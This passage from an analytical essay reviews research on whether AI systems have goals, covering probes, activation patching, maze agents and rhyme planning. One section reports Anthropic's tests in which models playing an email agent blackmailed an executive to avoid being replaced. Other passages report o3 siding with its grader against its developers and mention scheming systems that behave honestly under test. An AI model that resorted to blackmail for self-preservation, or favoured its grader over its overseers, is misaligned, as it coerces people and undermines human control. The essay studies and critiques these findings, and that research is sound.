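Rajcic and Søgaard think such problems are easy to address, and suggest that Everitt's measure might help because it accounts for what an agent can do. But in a grid without cheese, the best possible performance is the same as random performance, so Everitt's formula would divide zero by zero. It would be better to test the mouse where its choices affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which doesn't rule one out. The same caution applies to AI, since a system that wants something it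 cannot influence during a test will seem indifferent to it.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. An observer can always add another detail to the description of a goal and ask whether the animal's goal includes it, as with the mouse that might want one particular piece of cheese or any piece. This was a practical problem in the experiment with the enlarged target, where the algorithm favoured a goal that was too specific.

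Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, for example by swapping the cheese for pure protein. They will never rule out all but one, but they seldom need to. The o3 experiment showed that the late version often sided with the grader against its developers, which is what the developers most needed to know, even though it did not establish exactly what the model takes a "grader" to be.

The most serious objection to existing measures concerns interacting agents. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and the second sees the first walk away from it. The first may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move depends on which it is, and the first mouse's best move depends on what the second will conclude. To score either mouse, a researcher has to calculate what a mouse that wanted the cheese would do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially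 with the number of possible decisions. A researcher could script one mouse's moves and score the other, but this would show only how the other behaves towards a scripted rival. The problem has no general solution yet, and AI agents increasingly work with people and other agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting agents into realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour. But an observer who reports that an agent persisted has to say what it persisted in doing, which raises the problem of granularity again.

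Their conclusion that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder is too strong. A score depends on which choices and outcomes the researcher decides to measure. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but two people who agree on the reference point will get the same speed.

### Does "blackmail" need a blackmailer?

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language models played "Alex", an AI agent that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. In many runs the model wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose him. Anthropic reported "blackmail rates" of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80 per cent for GPT-4.1.

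Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, objects that the agent in these reports is only a grammatical subject. English requires a subject even in "it is raining", where nothing does the raining. Drawing on Nietzsche's critique of language, Costa thinks "the model blackmailed Kyle" similarly implies a chooser where there is none. A rate of 96 per cent suggests an entity that picked blackmail 96 times out of 100. Costa would instead ask how probable this continuation is, given this story.

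The story strongly influenced the models' behaviour. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and tried to imply that such behaviour was the only way for the model to protect its goals. Costa adds that the emails are full of betrayals, and that giving the model a name and a job makes talk of self-preservation more likely, because people in human writing tend to talk that way. The models also resorted to blackmail in versions where the company's aims conflicted with theirs but nobody threatened to replace them, so an instinct for self-preservation cannot fully explain the blackmail.

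Costa is right that the percentages describe how models respond to one carefully built situation, not the chance that a model will blackmail its user. In later work, Anthropic urges caution about such frequencies because it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the details to particular models.

The argument about grammar is weaker. Anyone can describe the mouse without mentioning a goal, by saying that it moves left with probability 0.9 when the cheese is on the left. MacDermott's measure starts from such probabilities and tests whether supposing a goal helps to predict them. Redescribing "blackmail" as a probable continuation therefore doesn't settle whether the model had a goal. To find out, researchers would have to vary the story, for example by stating that a threat could not stop the replacement. If the model still made threats at the same rate, they would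 look more like a habit of storytelling than a means of stopping the replacement.

Costa instead explains the models' outputs as coherent with the text the models have been given. This explains too much unless someone specifies beforehand which outputs would be incoherent. For example, when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent Claudius claimed it would make deliveries in a blazer, Costa explained this as coherence with an incoherent situation, which could cover almost any output.

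The promise-breaking experiment is also hard to explain by the story alone. Both copies of the late version of o3 faced the same task, but one broke its promise far more often because the two had previously learned different things about the grader. Costa could rightly reply that this training changed which continuations were probable, but it did so through stored information about what the grader would reward. A state that steers choices in this way is much of what people mean when they attribute a goal.

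## Looking for goals inside AI models

The experiment with o3 showed that the model's choices depended on stored information about its grader, but it did not show where in the model that information was. Researchers can look for such information directly in an artificial network. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes on a number called its activation. A researcher with a copy of the network can read every activation in it, whereas the electrodes in the two paralysed volunteers covered only five small patches of cortex. She can also change any activation, leave the rest alone, and rerun the same case, because the network, unlike a rat, keeps no memory of the previous run.

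Researchers can't tell what the numbers mean from this access alone, so they use probes, like those that found the board in Othello-GPT, and interventions, in which they change activations and see whether the output changes as expected. A common intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. As with decoding in brains, a probe may find information that the network never uses, but researchers can use an intervention to test whether the network uses it.

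### A maze network with a movable target

An early intervention on something like a goal used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in simulated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances in the maze. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path.

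The network has 128 "channels" about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected them and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

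Next, the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value. The network often went to the part of the maze that matched the altered activation instead of to the real cheese. The researchers could not send it everywhere, and places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Changing all eleven channels helped only slightly. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

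This resembles the experiment in which a laser moved a fly's goal signal. In both cases, a small change sent the system somewhere else without destroying its ability to get there. But the fly's signal stayed where it was when the landmark moved, so it was separate from what the fly saw, whereas the cheese channels follow the visible cheese. Changing them may be like moving the cup that the woman wants to drink from, which changes where she reaches but not her goal.

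Another edit supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if there were none. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, these edits seem to change something like a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a desire for it.

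Reaching the top-right corner is a better candidate for a stored goal, because the network tends to head there even when no cheese is visible. A follow-up post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels near the end of the network that seem to represent directions such as "go up" and "go right". When the cheese was outside the area where it had appeared in training, these channels often indicated the route to the corner rather than to the cheese. The mistaken goal may therefore depend on particular channels.

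Later work found more elaborate plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes channels in which a high activation at some location means the network will push a box in a certain direction when the box gets there. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path develop. The network can therefore abandon a route before taking it, which a Braitenberg vehicle cannot do.

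### Can a classifier recognise goal-directedness?

The maze researchers knew which goals to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed without specifying its goal. They consider a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to be goal-directed if it does nearly as well as possible for many "sparse" reward functions, which reward only a few situations. To do well when rewards are rare, a system usually has to look several steps ahead. One version of their score for a policy π is

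G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | any rewards)

The numerator is the probability of getting this policy by picking a sparse reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the corresponding probability when the reward function can be of any kind. These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which procedure produced a policy. If both procedures are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to sparse rewards, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

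The researchers first trained classifiers to tell near-optimal policies from random ones in small artificial problems with ten situations and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same situation, which near-optimal policies did less often. They then trained copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on a single random token. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems. It also correctly placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two.

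How often a model receives feedback evidently detectably affects its internals, but this may have little to do with goals. Learning from one random token per text does not require a model to look any further ahead than learning from all of them. The classifier also provides no information about what a model's goal might be.

### A language model in a grid

In February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined behavioural tests with probes. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, was instructed to reach a goal on a grid in as few steps as possible. Before each move it received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It wrote out its reasoning and then answered up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes. The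 agent attempted each of 300 grids ten times.

On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. In open rooms every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6 per cent were. The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent was not simply following a rule like "go right", which is what the program that appeared to collect coins had done.

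Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (75.5 per cent). The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Picking up a useless key is a little like the behaviour of the patients who put on a second pair of glasses because someone had handed them one.

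The researchers then probed the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and again at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered. One probe took the coordinates of a square and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, an open square or padding outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a map. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use one predicted move to predict the next.

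| What the probe had to find | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is on each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Number of steps to the goal | Wrong by 3.16 steps on average | Wrong by 2.67 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

The maps were blurred. Before the model began reasoning, the probe recognised the agent's square in 72 to 100 per cent of cases and the goal's square in 83 to 99 per cent, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guess for either was, on average, less than two steps from the correct square, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7 per cent for the more flexible probe.

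After the model reasoned, its activations contained less recoverable information about the layout and more about the next move. The researchers think reasoning reorganises the model's representations, since the layout matters less once the model has chosen a move. But they probed only three tokens at each stage, so the layout information might still have been available at other tokens.

The evidence for longer plans is weaker. The probe got five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing, but a probe that had learned only that agents tend to keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing. A larger version of the probe did not do consistently better, which suggests at least that the probe was not solving the grids by itself.

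If the agent relied on an inaccurate map, some of its mistakes should be correct moves on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, but some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent. The agent could also consult the text of the grid while it reasoned, so it did not have to rely on the map that the probe decoded.

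Another, simpler problem with calling the decoded location a goal is that the goal symbol was in the prompt, and the instructions always told the agent to go there. A probe could find the symbol's location equally well if the model had merely read it. To test for this, researchers could give the agent the same grid but tell it to avoid the goal square or go to a particular corner. If the probe still decoded the symbol's location, the model would be representing a place on the grid. If the decoded location moved to wherever the agent was now trying to go, it would be much closer to a goal representation.

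### From decoding to control

The grid-world researchers tried to change the agent's move by patching. They used pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers together changed it, whether at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. But replacing the activations for the grid's tokens at every layer amounts to giving the model a different grid, so this does not show where the model stores its goal.

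In October, an overlapping team reported a follow-up with the same model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 3,194 decisions in a single 9-by-9 layout with a key and a door. Before the agent reasoned, a probe could find its exact position 34.8 per cent of the time and was within one step 95.5 per cent of the time. After the agent reasoned, these figures fell to 13.1 and 60.8 per cent.

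They also measured a "belief-action gap", which is how much worse the agent's move was than the best available move, given the position decoded from its activations and the value it seemed to place on each position. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, so the agent's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become vaguer. The researchers inferred the agent's values from its choices, and this estimate is the weak point. On new cases, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

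Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at different points and forced an answer, which showed that the agent typically settled on a move about halfway through. In 753 decisions the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment to a move, and the forced answers had nearly always settled before that, usually by hundreds of tokens. The written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to when the model decides, but it still strongly influences the move. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the agent's move followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations from which they could decode the agent's beliefs had much less effect.

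### Planning a rhyme

Poetry provides stronger evidence of an internal plan. To finish a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the first, such as "night" after "fright", and choosing that word before starting the line may help. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such plans at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme. A probe may be able to decode the coming rhyme from a site's activations, but they call it a "causally active planning site" only if replacing those activations changes the rhyme.

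In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the rhyme from activity at the line break. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although this estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. The other two models hardly ever switched. They seem to have used the last word of the first line whenever they needed the rhyme. The probes alone would have suggested that all three models relied on a plan at the line break.

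In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the information to five attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Using only these five, they reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had found signs of a similar plan at the line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A planned word should also affect the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that in all 23 models tested, steering the model towards a particular noun also changed the article before it, as someone might write "an" because the next word will be "owl". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger models are better at adapting the preceding words to a target word, though its evidence that this is a general form of planning is uncertain. Adapting earlier words to a planned word is better evidence of a goal than just producing that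 word, because it shows the expected outcome influencing the steps towards it.

### Objections to probing for goals

A researcher training a probe has to label the examples, and so must first decide what counts as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the result therefore describes how well the researcher's model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. For example, probes of Othello-GPT give very different results depending on whether the researcher labels the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player about to move.

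The labels limit what a probe can find, but they do not guarantee that the probe will find it. Even with correct labels, the linear probe did badly on the grid. Interventions depend even less on the labels. Ma and Rui used the same definition of a rhyme for every model, but the patch at the line break worked on only one of the three largest.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. Sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, though, and the probes in the other studies read activations, not connection strengths. The result also shows only that this classifier could not find a code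 shared across separate networks. Each fly's compass also has its own alignment, yet researchers found and moved the goal signal in individual flies.

They also cite El-Gaby's mice, whose neurons tracked progress towards a drink, as evidence that animals can reach a goal without representing it. But other neurons in the same animals carried information about where the mice would go next.

Another objection is that internal evidence cannot settle what a state is without evidence about behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede give the example of the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may act as though her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide action, so a probe might not distinguish them, but acceptance should vary more with what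 is at stake. Researchers would have to observe the system in a range of situations to tell them apart.

Friedman and Duede, borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, say that nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They also describe research on fish that sense objects with electric fields. Scientists had to watch the fish hunt before they realised that signals from prey affect a small part of the field, and this led them to the brain mechanism that filters such signals. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation.

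Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms can be valuable, and they are right that a decoded state needs a connection to behaviour before anyone calls it a desire. But every intervention described here already measures behaviour, if only in a narrow setting. Behavioural evidence alone is not enough either, because a scheming system and an honest one could act identically in every test. Internal and behavioural evidence are most useful together. For instance, a researcher could change a suspected goal state and then check whether the model's behaviour changes consistently across many tasks.

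*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store and stabilise information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. To test for storage, a researcher could remove whatever indicates the goal and see whether the system keeps pursuing it. The flies that returned to their chosen direction after twelve hours in darkness would pass this test, but the cheese channels would probably fail because they track cheese in the network's current input. To test for stability, a researcher could disturb the internal state slightly and see whether it recovers.

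### Which of these are goal representations?

A goal representation must stand for an outcome and help steer action towards it. The best example in a language model is Gemma-3-27B's activity at the line break in rhyming verse. This activity carries information about a rhyme the model has not yet written, and changing the activity often changes the rhyme. But the rhyme is only a few words away, and nobody has shown that the model would stop producing the rhyme if it lost its value.

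The cheese channels steer the maze network, but they seem to represent the cheese's location rather than the goal of reaching it. They meet the definition only if a target's location counts as an outcome. The Sokoban network's path channels represent the steps of a plan, which are closer to means than ends. The classifiers that Xu and Rivera trained do not identify any outcome, so they provide no evidence of a goal representation.

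The grid-world agent has a goal in the broad sense, since it is disposed to reach the same square from many starting points and through many layouts. Its activations contain information about that square, but the researchers have not shown that this information guides its moves. The instructions and the written reasoning are better candidates for a goal representation, because they state the outcome in words and changing the reasoning changes the agent's moves. If the text counts as part of the agent, the agent has a goal representation, and most of it may be outside the network.

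*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring that a goal also combine with other goals and with new knowledge. Someone who wants both to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can aim to run it uninjured, and will change her training if she learns that her shoes are harming her knees. The agent's trip to fetch a key is a modest behavioural example of this, because the agent used a fact about doors to reach its goal. No one has yet found a state inside a language model that represents a goal, combines with others in this way and redirects the model's behaviour across different tasks when researchers change it.
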